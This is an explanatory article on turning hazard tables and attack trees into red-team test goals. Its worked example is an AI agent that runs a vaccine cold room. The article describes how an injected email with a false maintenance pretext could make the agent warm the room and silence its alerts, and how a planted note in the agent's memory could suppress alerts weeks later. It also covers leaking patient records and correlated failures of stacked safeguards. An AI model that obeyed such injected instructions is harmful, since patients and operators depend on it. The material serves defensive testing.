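# Deriving red-team test goals from hazard analyses and attack trees

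## What hazard analysis, attack trees and red teaming are

Before a system goes into service, safety engineers use hazard analysis to list the ways it could fail and hurt someone. A red team is a group of security testers who attack a system on behalf of its owners to find its weaknesses. The red team can take an entry from the engineers' list, treat it as an attacker's goal, work out the steps an attacker would need to reach it, and try those steps on the real system. An attack tree is a diagram of those steps.

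### Hazard analysis

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. A research report from VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, distinguishes the hazard from the loss, which is the unwanted outcome. The hazard comes before the loss, and designers can eliminate or control it. For example, a refrigerated vaccine store that warms up without anyone noticing is in a hazardous state. No one has been harmed yet, and no one will be if a nurse checks the thermometer in time. The loss occurs if clinics inject patients with spoiled vaccine. This distinction helps testers because they can produce a hazard in a test store and observe it without putting patients at risk.

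Functional hazard analysis (FHA) goes through a system function by function. The air-traffic manual *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015) requires only a description of the system's high-level functions beforehand, so engineers can start while they are still defining the system. For each function, they ask how it could fail and what would follow. Each row of the resulting table is a failure condition, which consists of a particular way a function can fail, its effect and a severity grade. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's current guidance for large airplanes, uses five grades: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Failures with worse grades must be rarer. The US rule, as reprinted on the site CustomsMobile, defines a major failure condition as one that leaves the airplane or its crew less able to cope, for example by significantly reducing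 safety margins.

Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools such as email, databases or machine controls, runs the cooling and the alarms of the vaccine store. Two rows of an invented FHA, with the aviation grades borrowed, might look like this:

| Function | How it fails | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vaccines cold | Cooling stops and the alarm sounds | Staff move the stock and throw some doses away | Minor |
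| Warn staff when the store leaves its safe temperature | The store warms up and no alarm sounds | Clinics give patients vaccine that no longer protects them | Hazardous |

The store gets equally warm in both rows, and the second is dangerous only because the alarm is silent. Neither row lists a cause. Either a dead sensor or an intruder could silence the alarm, which makes the table useful to someone planning an attack. Engineers have also begun to apply the method to AI. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, analyzed the mission planner for two package-delivery robots as a US Navy exercise. They graded each function by how autonomous and safety-critical it was, and the grades determined how much checking the software needed.

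A fault tree runs in the other direction, from one bad event down to its causes. Engineers have drawn them since the 1960s, according to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022). The analyst puts the event at the top, asks what could have caused it, and then asks the same about each cause. Causes are joined by AND if all of them must occur and by OR if one is enough. For example, the store warms up unnoticed if the cooling fails AND the alarm fails, and the alarm fails if the sensor dies OR the battery runs flat. *Attack of the Trees! A Modified Fault Tree Approach to System Security*, a conference abstract on adapting the method to security, mentions that engineers can also estimate how likely the top event is and which component contributes most to it. These calculations assume that failures behave like random events, though, and failures caused by software and people do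 not.

That last objection comes from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that examines commands and feedback instead of broken parts. STPA starts from the observation that accidents also happen when every component works. In one of the handbook's examples, the Mars Polar Lander's software had to cut the descent engines when sensors on the legs signaled touchdown. Deploying the legs set off the same signal, so the software shut the engines down 40 meters above the surface, even though no component had failed.

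STPA has four steps (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*). The analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure (who commands what, and what information comes back), look for unsafe control actions, and then look for the scenarios that would produce them. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong or mistimed, or lasts for the wrong length of time. A later version of the course (Thomas, 2024, *STPA Introduction*) applies this scheme to the lander. The command to disable the thrusters was unsafe because incorrect feedback had made the controller's internal model wrongly show the craft on the ground. An attacker who can falsify feedback could cause the same result, and an extension of the method, STPA-Sec, covers this possibility.

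Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, often ones involving software. This claim warrants some caution, because Leveson developed the method and the handbook refers readers to talks at MIT's own STPA workshops for the comparisons. A narrower version is easier to accept. A slide deck hosted by INCOSE, the systems-engineering society, shows fault trees covering scenarios in which something fails and harm follows, and STPA also covering those in which harm follows without any failure. If that is right, the choice of hazard analysis already affects what a red team will look for.

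### Attack trees

An attack tree applies the logic of a fault tree to deliberate acts. The attacker's aim is at the root, and below it are the steps toward that aim, joined by AND or OR, down to basic actions at the leaves. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the method's history. Weiss, borrowing from reliability engineering, published a "threat logic tree" in 1991 for gaining administrator rights on a Unix computer, and Amoroso wrote about threat trees in 1994. The name "attack tree" appeared in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998). That paper also describes possible adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and proposes defending only against attacks that some adversary could mount and would want to.

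One of the paper's four writers, the security specialist Bruce Schneier, had filed a patent on attack trees in December 1996, and he usually gets the credit for the whole idea because of his magazine article *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999). The article uses a safe as its example. The root is "open the safe", and under it is an OR node with four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which is an AND node because the thief has to both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

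Analysts can then assign values to the leaves and carry them upward. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child and an AND node costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's made-up figures for breaking into a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of getting into the safe would rise only to $60,000, the price of hiring thugs to threaten him. Schneier's other example was PGP, an email encryption program. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, but the tree included much easier attacks, such as recording what the victim types.

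*An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) treats a successful attack as a set of leaves that together make the root true. An attack route is such a set with no leaf the attacker could have skipped. An analyst can list all the routes in a tree with simple algebra.

None of this guarantees that the tree is complete. Schneier advises thinking of all the attacks against a goal, then giving the tree to someone else to add more, possibly over several months. He concedes that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* about their own small tree for breaking into a server. The tree contains hidden assumptions about the attacker and the system, so nobody can tell from the diagram whether it includes the most important attacks. Confidence in such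 a tree depends heavily on the expertise of the team that built it.

*Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a review of 70 kinds of attack diagram, notes that software for generating them usually relies only on data from vulnerability scans, so it leaves out attacks such as social engineering, the deception of people. The textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014), which shares its title with Schneier's article, recommends using the trees to find threats, to organize threats that analysts found by other means, or both. How much a team learns depends a good deal on which of these it does.

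### Red teaming and its critics

A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system on behalf of its defenders to find weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the color red to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency began using red teams on classified computer systems in the 1980s, and the practice then spread through cybersecurity. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

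Red teaming has a narrower meaning for language models than in the military or cybersecurity, where a red team attacks an organization by any available route. In the definition that Majumdar and colleagues quote, participants interact with the model to uncover incorrect or harmful behavior, in practice by typing prompts. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. Majumdar and colleagues object that the field "overindexes on model-specific behaviors" and neglects how a model works inside an application and how its outputs affect the world.

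Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, support a similar complaint with counts. They charted which stages of a red-team engagement appear in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. In every AI paper, the team exploited an AI component. None reported the preparatory stages of agreeing on scope, scanning the system and analyzing its vulnerabilities, and none reported an attack on the conventional software around the model. The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none reported a team exploiting an AI component. Because the chart covers only publications, it may well make commercial practice look narrower than it is. A researcher who breaks a model to write about it has less reason to scan a network than a team with a client does.

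The criticism about harm is harder to dismiss. Jailbreaks are attacks that get a model to produce content its developers forbid. Sinha and colleagues cite critics who say that jailbreak researchers often don't specify who the attacker is, overlook that a web search might turn up the same content, and focus on small gains in attack success rate rather than real-world effects. A hospital or warehouse can't tell from a 60% success rate on a set of forbidden questions whether anyone could get hurt.

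Not everyone agrees that cybersecurity is the right model. Sinha and colleagues report the objection that AI differs so much from other software that the old structure would stifle progress. They reply that attackers ignore the distinction and target the weakest link. Majumdar and colleagues also want to borrow from cybersecurity, but admit that its practices may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically.

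### Goals from a hazard list

Both papers recommend basing tests on something that matters outside the model. Sinha and colleagues recommend an explicit threat model and a ranking of targets by risk. Majumdar and colleagues recommend involving red teams from the start of a project, when stakeholders in a system should spell out "what they absolutely cannot allow it to do". An FHA already contains much of that information, along with severities.

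To use it, a team rewrites a row as a test goal that states who attacks, with what access, and what observable state they try to bring about. For the second row of the store's table, the goal might be that an outsider who can only send email to the agent keeps the store above its safe temperature for an hour without setting off an alarm. A tester can meet this goal by using a flaw in ordinary software to silence the alarm, without touching the AI model, but not by getting the agent to write an offensive sentence.

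In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue for borrowing methods from older engineering fields. The standard formula for risk multiplies the frequency of each possible bad event by its consequence and adds up the products. They argue that this is impractical for systems built on language models because nobody can list all the events or estimate their frequencies, especially when attackers adapt. They prefer methods that work without probabilities, such as fault trees and hazard identification. An earlier project reviewed a catalog of more than 100 such strategies for reducing a language model's factual errors. The reviewers judged 15% highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or adopted another 31%. These results are encouraging, but they come from one project that dealt with errors rather than attacks, and the reviewers rated the ideas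 as promising before anyone had tried them.

Developers may know that a harm is possible without knowing how someone could cause it, so testing an entry on their hazard list may still reveal an unexpected attack. But because the developers wrote the list, a red team that works from it may only confirm, at some expense, dangers they had already thought of and miss the ones they had not. The question for each use of the method, in aircraft, cars, hospitals or elsewhere, is therefore whether goals from the list reveal new ways to attack or only confirm what the developers expected. The answer can come in three degrees.

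- A new hazard is a harm that was not on the list. If testers get the store's agent to send patients' vaccination records to a stranger, a table about temperatures and alarms has no row for it.
- A new route is an unforeseen way to a listed harm. The tree for the silent alarm might have branches for a jammed sensor and a stolen password, and the testers might instead send so many false alarms that the staff mute them.
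- A new instance is a fresh example of a foreseen way. If the tree already has a branch for prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that an AI system follows as if it were an instruction, then one more email that works this way is a new instance. It helps with repairs and shows that the branch is real, but developers learn no new kind of attack from it.

These labels depend on how detailed the developers' hazard list and attack tree are. If a branch of the tree reads "the agent receives misleading input", almost any attack on the agent counts as a new instance, but the same findings would look like new routes in a tree with fifty precise branches. Similarly, a hazard list with the row "patients come to harm" already covers almost any hazard that testing could find. A fair comparison uses the list and tree as they stood before testing began. If nobody has published those versions,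 any verdict on novelty is partly a guess.

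## Turning a hazard table into test goals, worked through for a vaccine store

This section applies the whole method to a fictional vaccine store, with invented costs and probabilities. An AI agent looks after a regional pharmacy's vaccine cold room, which must stay between 2 and 8 °C. The agent reads a temperature sensor, controls the cooler, and texts the pharmacist if the temperature leaves that range. It also reads the store's email, where suppliers and technicians announce deliveries and maintenance visits, and opens the clinics' appointment lists to estimate how many doses they will need.

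### The hazard table

The agent's two safety functions are to keep the vaccines within the range and to alert the pharmacist when that fails. The analysts' hazard table starts with the two rows from the earlier example and adds two more, graded on the same aviation scale.

| Failure condition | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling lost, with an alert | The pharmacist moves the stock and throws some doses away | Minor |
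| Cooling lost, without an alert | Clinics give patients vaccine that no longer protects them | Hazardous |
| Stock frozen, with an alert | The pharmacist throws the whole stock away and clinics cancel appointments | Major |
| False alarm | The pharmacist sets good stock aside until someone has checked it | Minor |

Under *Vaccine Storage and Handling* (2026), guidance from the US public health agency CDC, providers must not use vaccines stored outside the recommended temperatures unless someone has confirmed that they are still safe and effective. A pharmacist who gets an alert can follow this rule, but without one will send the doses out as usual. According to CDC's *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit*, storage and handling errors lead to many patients being revaccinated every year. The silent failure is graded hazardous, not catastrophic, because patients can be revaccinated. Another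 analyst might disagree, since an outbreak among people who wrongly think they are protected could kill some of them.

Under the same rule, each false alarm leaves the stock in doubt until somebody confirms that it is safe to use. An attacker who only wanted to delay a vaccination campaign could do so by causing the hazard in this row, without spoiling any doses.

### The attack tree

The red team rewrites the worst row as an attacker's aim, "stock spoils and nobody is alerted". This root is slightly wider than the row, because stock can spoil by freezing as well as by warming up. The attacker needs the temperature to leave the range and no alert to arrive, so the root is an AND node. Each of these two conditions is an OR node with three possible steps under it.

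| Branch | Step | Access needed | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature leaves the range | *Message*: text in an email makes the agent change the target temperature | Email | $200 | 10% |
| | *Login*: someone switches the cooler off through its remote maintenance page | Maintenance password | $3,000 | 30% |
| | *Power*: someone in the building cuts the cooler's power | Entry to the building | $1,500 | 60% |
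| No alert arrives | *Message*: text in an email makes the agent hold back its alerts | Email | $200 | 10% |
| | *Sensor*: someone tampers with the sensor so that it keeps reporting 5 °C | Entry to the building | $1,000 | 50% |
| | *Phone number*: someone replaces the pharmacist's number in the contact list | Staff password | $800 | 40% |

In a real project, the costs and chances would usually come from expert judgment, and a language model might draft the tree.

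*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the rules for finding the routes in such a tree. A leaf's only route is the leaf itself. An OR node has all the routes of its children. An AND node combines each route to one child with each route to the other. Each branch of the store's tree has three one-step routes, so the root has three times three, or nine, two-step routes.

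The same procedure works for costs and probabilities with different operations. For cost, an OR node takes the minimum and an AND node takes the sum, as in Schneier's safe. For the probability of the most likely route, an OR node takes the maximum and an AND node multiplies. The grid gives the cost and chance of success for all nine routes, with steps against the cooling on the left and steps against the alert along the top.

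| | *Message* | *Sensor* | *Phone number* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Message* | $400, 1% | $1,200, 5% | $1,000, 4% |
| *Login* | $3,200, 3% | $4,000, 15% | $3,800, 12% |
| *Power* | $1,700, 6% | $2,500, 30% | $2,300, 24% |

An analyst who wants only the cheapest route and the one most likely to succeed can skip the grid. The cheapest steps against the cooling and the alert cost $200 each, so the cheapest route costs $400. The steps most likely to succeed have chances of 60% and 50%, so the likeliest route, cutting the power and tampering with the sensor, has a 30% chance. The $400 route would appeal to someone far away who can tolerate frequent failure, while the 30% route requires someone in the building.

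The chance that an attacker succeeds by any route needs a separate calculation. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that it doesn't fit the general scheme, because it adds up all successful attacks, including those with unnecessary steps. Instead, an OR node adds the chances of its children and subtracts the overlap. An attacker who tries all three steps against the cooling has a 75% chance of succeeding with at least one (1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4). For the alert, the chance is 73% (1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6). Multiplying the two gives 55%, much higher than the 30% for the best single route. A team that reports only the most likely route therefore understates the danger from an attacker who tries every step.

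The nine routes don't show the order of the steps, which matters here because the pharmacist gets a text if the temperature rises before the attacker has dealt with the alerts. A stricter kind of node, the sequential AND, requires its steps to succeed from left to right. In the store's tree, dealing with the alerts would come first. The arithmetic is the same either way, but testers need to know the order before they carry out a route.

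### One message against two safeguards

The top left cell of the grid would reassure a safety engineer. The agent follows injected instructions about the cooling one time in ten, and those about the alerts equally often, so if the two failures are independent, both should happen one time in a hundred. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same calculation for safeguards on AI systems in general. Ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion.

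Without assuming independence, the chance that both safeguards fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If the safeguards are independent, the second number is still one in ten. Independence is often a fair approximation for worn-out parts, because a leaking refrigerant pipe has no effect on a phone network.

An attacker can look for an input that defeats both safeguards. Suppose an email falsely says that technicians are servicing the cooler, and the agent treats this as true. During a real service visit, the agent ought to accept an unusual target temperature and hold back its alerts, so the one false premise causes both failures. If almost every message that works on the cooling also works on the alerts, the two safeguards fail together about one time in ten. That is ten times the safety engineer's figure, even though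 each safeguard is as reliable as the engineer thought. If only half of those messages also worked on the alerts, the rate would be one in twenty.

The two *message* leaves in the store's tree are the same leaf in two places. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a small tree to show how this leads to wrong totals. An attacker needs (*a* or *b*) and (*b* or *c*), and steps *a*, *b* and *c* cost 3, 2 and 4. An analyst working upward from the leaves counts *b* twice and gets a cost of 4, but doing *b* once satisfies both conditions, so the correct cost is 2. The same mistake in the store's tree gives $400 and 1% instead of $200 and about 10%.

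Since the single message is enough, the analysts can also drop the four routes that pair it with another step, because the attacker could skip that step. This cuts the list from nine routes to five, which are the message alone and the four combinations of *login* or *power* with *sensor* or *phone number*. The analysts should keep the four discarded routes on file, because a repair can bring some of them back. If the pharmacy moves the alerts to a separate device that never reads email, a message can still change the temperature but can't silence the alert. An attacker would then have to combine it with the *sensor* or *phone number* step, so those two routes return to the list.

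In a tree with six leaves, anyone can find shared steps by hand. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. Some measures stay correct even if a shared step is counted twice. For example, if the analysts rate each step by the skill it needs, and rate a route by its hardest step, counting a step twice doesn't change the route's rating.

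Engineers knew that independence was a risky assumption long before AI agents existed. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, tested it on programs that different people wrote independently to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial shared failure.

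If the pharmacy has a second language model check the first one's actions, the second may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These were benchmark questions, not attacks, so the result suggests but doesn't prove that the second model would miss the first one's errors.

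*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study closer to the store's situation, tested seven layers of defense against jailbreaks on one open model. All fifteen pairs of layers that the researchers could measure tended to fail together, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. Most of this pattern disappeared when they compared attacks of similar difficulty, and they concluded that their data could not identify its cause. The layers may share specific flaws, or some attacks may be hard for any defense to catch. The cause matters for repairing the layers, but it makes little difference to the risk, because an attacker will use whichever attacks get through.

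Analysts can still put an upper limit on the chance that all the safeguards fail if they can estimate γ, the probability that a shared cause disables several at once. According to *SAGE* (2026), a framework for AI safeguards, that chance is at most γ plus the product of the safeguards' separate failure rates, assuming they fail independently when the shared cause is absent. If γ is 5% and each safeguard otherwise fails one time in ten, the limit is 6% for two safeguards and 5.1% for three, and it never drops below 5% however many the pharmacy adds. *SAGE* lists shared training data, base models, policies and infrastructure as reasons why safeguards fail together. The store's cooling control and alerts share all of these because one agent handles both.

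A cheap, simple device may therefore be worth more to the store than a second complex one. The *Checklist for Safe Vaccine Storage and Handling* (2024) already recommends that clinics use a calibrated temperature monitor with its own out-of-range alarm, low-battery indicator and data logger. An attacker can't manipulate such a device with a persuasive email, but it could still share a power supply or phone line with the agent, and the red team should check for that.

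### Repeated tries

A one-in-ten chance per message also understates the risk from an attacker, who, unlike a random fault, can easily send another email if the first fails. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10% per message, that chance is 65% for ten tries and 96% for thirty. Even at the engineer's figure of 1%, it is 26% for thirty tries.

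The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which experiments only partly support. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a small open model had to summarize text that contained an injected but harmless tool command. Different tries were close to independent, with a dispersion ratio of 1.24, where 1 would mean complete independence. Resending the same prompt helped the attacker less than sending a new one, though the estimated chance of success after ten tries was still 93.6%. Because the model was very small, that figure is weak evidence about commercial agents.

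Larger models have much lower success rates. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report that accompanies the model, includes results from 1,804 prompt-injection attacks that the security company Gray Swan ran in 37 scenarios. Against the earlier Claude Fable 5, a single try succeeded 0.6% of the time. The formula predicts 8.6% after 15 tries, and the measured rate was 6.5%. Against Claude Opus 5, a single try succeeded 0.4% of the time, and after 15 tries the formula predicts 5.8% and the measured rate was 4.8%. The measured rates are probably lower because some scenarios are easy to attack and others almost impossible, so a long run of failures suggests that the attacker is facing a hard one.

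Anthropic's adaptive tests show the same bunching more clearly. An automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, the same ones it had been trained on. With an extra detector for injected text in place, 0.39% of its tries against Opus 5 succeeded. The formula, which assumes that every scenario is equally weak, predicts at least one success in about 22 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 11. Although that prediction was twice the actual number, the single-try rate was far more misleading, because a manager who heard "0.39%" would hardly guess that the attacker had succeeded in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

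Anthropic calls this test deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system and risk detection with each try. Both points apply to the store, where a pharmacist might notice thirty strange emails. But an attacker could refine the message on a different model and send the store only the best version, so counting suspicious emails at the store would miss most of the attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models, in which attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time.

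### Choosing routes by access

A team rarely has time to test every route, and the attacker's access is a good basis for choosing among them. The table of steps lists the access each step needs, so the team can cross out the steps a given attacker can't take and combine the rest into routes to test.

An outsider who can only send email has one of the original nine routes, which uses the *message* step against both safeguards. A former technician who can send email and still has the maintenance password has two routes. A temporary worker who can enter the building, send email and use a colleague's password has six, because they can take two steps against the cooling and three against the alert. The other three routes need the maintenance password.

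Cutting the list like this assumes that access stays as the team imagines it. An outsider might persuade a technician to give away the maintenance password, which would reopen a route the team had crossed out. Gadyatskaya and colleagues warned about such hidden assumptions in hand-built trees. The simplest protection is to write the reason for discarding each route next to it.

### Two test goals

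The team picks the outsider's message and one of the temporary worker's routes, and writes each as a test goal.

| | Email goal | Insider goal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who wants the vaccination campaign to fail | A temporary worker with a grudge |
| Access | Can email the store; has no password and can't enter the building | Can enter the building and knows a colleague's password |
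| Route | One message that affects both the cooling and the alerts | Replace the pharmacist's phone number, then cut the cooler's power |
| Target state | The room stays outside 2–8 °C for an hour and the pharmacist doesn't know | The same |
| Success check | A separate data logger shows the hour outside the range, and the pharmacist on duty has not responded | The same |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first success or after 30 different messages | Stop at the first success, after three visits, or when someone challenges the tester |

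The testers use a spare cold room with expired vials.

The target state needs exact wording because a vague one leads to arguments afterwards. Gadyatskaya and colleagues describe a formal language by Mantel and Probst that distinguishes reaching a goal at some moment from reaching it and keeping it from then on. The store's goal falls in between, since it requires the cold room to stay out of range for one continuous hour. A room that goes to 8.1 °C for a few seconds when someone opens the door has technically left the range, and nobody would count that as an attack. One hour is an arbitrary choice, but the testers and the developers can agree on it beforehand.

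The success check has two parts, as in the public competition, where an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the attack met criteria for concealment. In the vaccine store, a room that warms and triggers an alert matches only the first row of the hazard table. The testers should still record that result, because it shows that one branch of the attack tree is feasible.

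The check relies on the data logger and the pharmacist because the agent's own records can mislead. In the insider goal, the agent notices the rising temperature, texts the number in its contact list and records that it has sent an alert, so the safeguard appears to have worked. No one has manipulated the AI model, so a red team that only tried to trick the model would miss this route.

The limit of 30 messages comes from the formula for repeated tries. If the true success rate is 10%, 29 independent tries have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Thirty failures are therefore fairly good evidence against a success rate that high, but poor evidence against a 1% rate, which would need 299 tries for the same confidence. The messages have to differ, since the team learns much less from sending the same one thirty times. Three visits by the insider are too few to estimate a success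 rate, and that test is meant only to find out whether the route exists.

If the email goal succeeds, the developers learn that one message is enough to defeat both the cooling and the alerts. Their tree already included injected messages against each, but it treated them as separate steps and gave the pair a 1% chance. The discovery is probably best called a new route made of foreseen parts. It changes the repair, because strengthening either safeguard alone would leave the dependence between them in place. A second message with a different pretext would be only a new instance of that route.

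The tree also has a gap that testers could find. Its root is that nobody is alerted, but the branch beneath it covers only the case where no alert arrives. In the earlier example of a new route, false alarms lead the staff to mute the alerts, so the real alert would arrive unread. None of the nine routes includes this, although the analysts had listed "false alarm" in their hazard table. They graded it minor, which is right for a single false alarm, but the grade gave nobody a reason to look further. The success check would count this attack because it tests whether the pharmacist responded. A check based on the branch would test only whether the phone received a text, so it would record the attack as a failure.

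### Harms that the table leaves out

Other findings, such as the leak of patients' records given earlier as an example of a new hazard, can't fit anywhere in the tree. The agent opens the clinics' appointment lists, which contain patients' names, and a tester's email might get it to reply with a list. The room stays at 5 °C and the alerts work, so no function in the table has failed. Adding branches to the tree wouldn't help, because leaking a name doesn't spoil the stock.

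The same goes for an attacker who uses the agent's account to send believable fraudulent invoices to clinics, or who runs up a huge bill by giving the agent endless work. In all these cases, the agent does something extra while still doing its job. A table of how each function can fail has trouble with extra behavior, because analysts list what a system is for, and an agent with an email account can do much more than that.

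The analysts could add a function such as "keep patient records private", which would give the leak its own row, grade and tree. Adding it is easy, but whether anyone thinks of it depends on who takes part in the analysis, and refrigeration engineers may not know that the agent opens appointment lists. The red team should therefore spend some of its time testing without a goal, or at least be allowed to report anything else it finds while pursuing one.

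### Where this fits in OWASP's manual

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on October 20, 2026. The manual gives security teams a standard sequence of eight phases for the rest of the work: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

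The hazard table and the test goals belong in planning. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the draft that OWASP released for public comment in July has a planning phase in which teams set objectives and rules of engagement. These correspond to the target states, access limits and stopping rules in the store's two goals. Under OWASP's separate guide, *AI security testing*, teams also begin by setting objectives, which they align with the organization's risk management requirements. A hazard table can supply those requirements, but a team without one can still follow either guide.

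Building the tree is closer to attack surface mapping. NeuralTrust describes that phase as listing every point where someone could reach or influence the system, then checking those points against lists of known threats to get a test plan. The store's analysts worked in the opposite direction, from possible damage back to the entry points. Most of the work on the tree depends on the results of reconnaissance. For example, the analysts couldn't write the *login* step without knowing that the cooler has a remote maintenance page.

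The later phases can also use the table and the formulas. Impact assessment can use the severity grades in the hazard table, which the developers agreed to before anyone attacked the system. For reporting, NeuralTrust mentions the attack success rate and pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. Pass@k is the measured counterpart of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In remediation, successful attacks become regression tests that developers rerun after every change. For the store, these should include the two discarded routes that return when the alerts move to a separate device.

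The store's tree covers persistence worst of all the phases, and it has no leaf for an attacker who waits. In NeuralTrust's account, testers in this phase find out whether a compromise can outlast a single session, for example by corrupting the agent's memory. If the store's agent keeps notes, a false maintenance notice could stay in them and hold back alerts weeks later, when an ordinary breakdown stops the cooler. The attacker would then need only one successful step, planting the notice, before waiting for a breakdown.

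Comparing the tree with the map of the attack surface can also reveal rows missing from the hazard table before testing starts. Each step in the tree should correspond to a point on the map, such as the email inbox, the maintenance page, the sensor or the contact list. The map would also include the appointment lists, which no step in the tree uses. The analysts would then have a reason to ask what someone could do with those lists, and to add patient privacy to the table.

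## Aircraft and process plants: attack analysis that starts from safety lists

The vaccine store's analysts had to write a hazard table before anyone could draw an attack tree. Aircraft makers and chemical plants already had such tables when computer attacks became a safety problem, and both industries extended them. Aircraft makers estimate how hard it would be for an attacker to cause a dangerous condition. Plant engineers check whether one attacker could both start an accident and disable everything meant to stop it.

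### Aircraft: from failure conditions to threat conditions

EUROCAE writes European standards for aviation equipment. When it announced ED-203A, its document on security methods, it wrote, "Existing safety processes have not had to consider intentional disruption" (EUROCAE, 2018). The FHA's limits on how often a failure may occur don't work for attacks, because nobody can measure how often someone will decide to attack.

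*AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) sets out the approach of EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. Manufacturers may use another method if EASA accepts it. The guidance grades threat conditions, which are unsafe states of an aircraft that someone causes through unauthorized electronic interference. The grades come from CS xx.1309, the European rules for aircraft systems, which also supply the severity scale for an FHA. EASA doesn't mention the FHA, but because the scale is the same, an analyst can reuse an FHA row and its grade and change only the cause.

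Suppose a functional hazard assessment (FHA) rates "both pilots' displays show the same wrong altitude, with no warning" as catastrophic. A faulty computer could cause this, and so could someone who loads altered software during maintenance. The crew is in equal danger either way, so the threat condition is also catastrophic.

EASA judges risk by the severity of a condition and the difficulty of the attack, which replaces the failure rate. A severe condition can be acceptable if causing it is hard enough. Acceptability also depends on the type of aircraft. In EASA's example, a threat condition with a major effect might be unacceptable on a large airplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

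To judge the difficulty, analysts need to know the possible attack paths. They can look for these with a threat tree, which is an attack tree with a threat condition at its root. In the altitude example, the root would be an AND node, because the attacker has to falsify the altitude and prevent the warning. EASA doesn't prescribe a diagram, and its steps run in the opposite direction, from the aircraft's assets to the attack paths to their safety consequences. Starting from the FHA ensures that analysts consider every graded condition, but they may find an attack whose consequence isn't in the FHA if they start from the assets.

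Attack testing comes late in EASA's procedure. The manufacturer identifies the risks, adds protections and then checks those protections through analysis, robustness testing, inspections and reviews. Testing "from the perspective of a potential adversary" follows only when necessary. Because the testers are checking protections against risks the manufacturer already knows about, they are more likely to find new instances of known hazards, or perhaps new routes to them, than new hazards.

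EASA says that once an aircraft is in service, its manufacturer should assess threats that earlier analyses did not foresee. When an operator reports a malfunction, the manufacturer should consider whether an attack caused it.

The guidance covers only threats to safety. If someone copied passengers' payment details from the cabin entertainment system, the aircraft would fly normally, so the theft would not be a threat condition. The vaccine store's table left out the leak of patients' records for the same reason.

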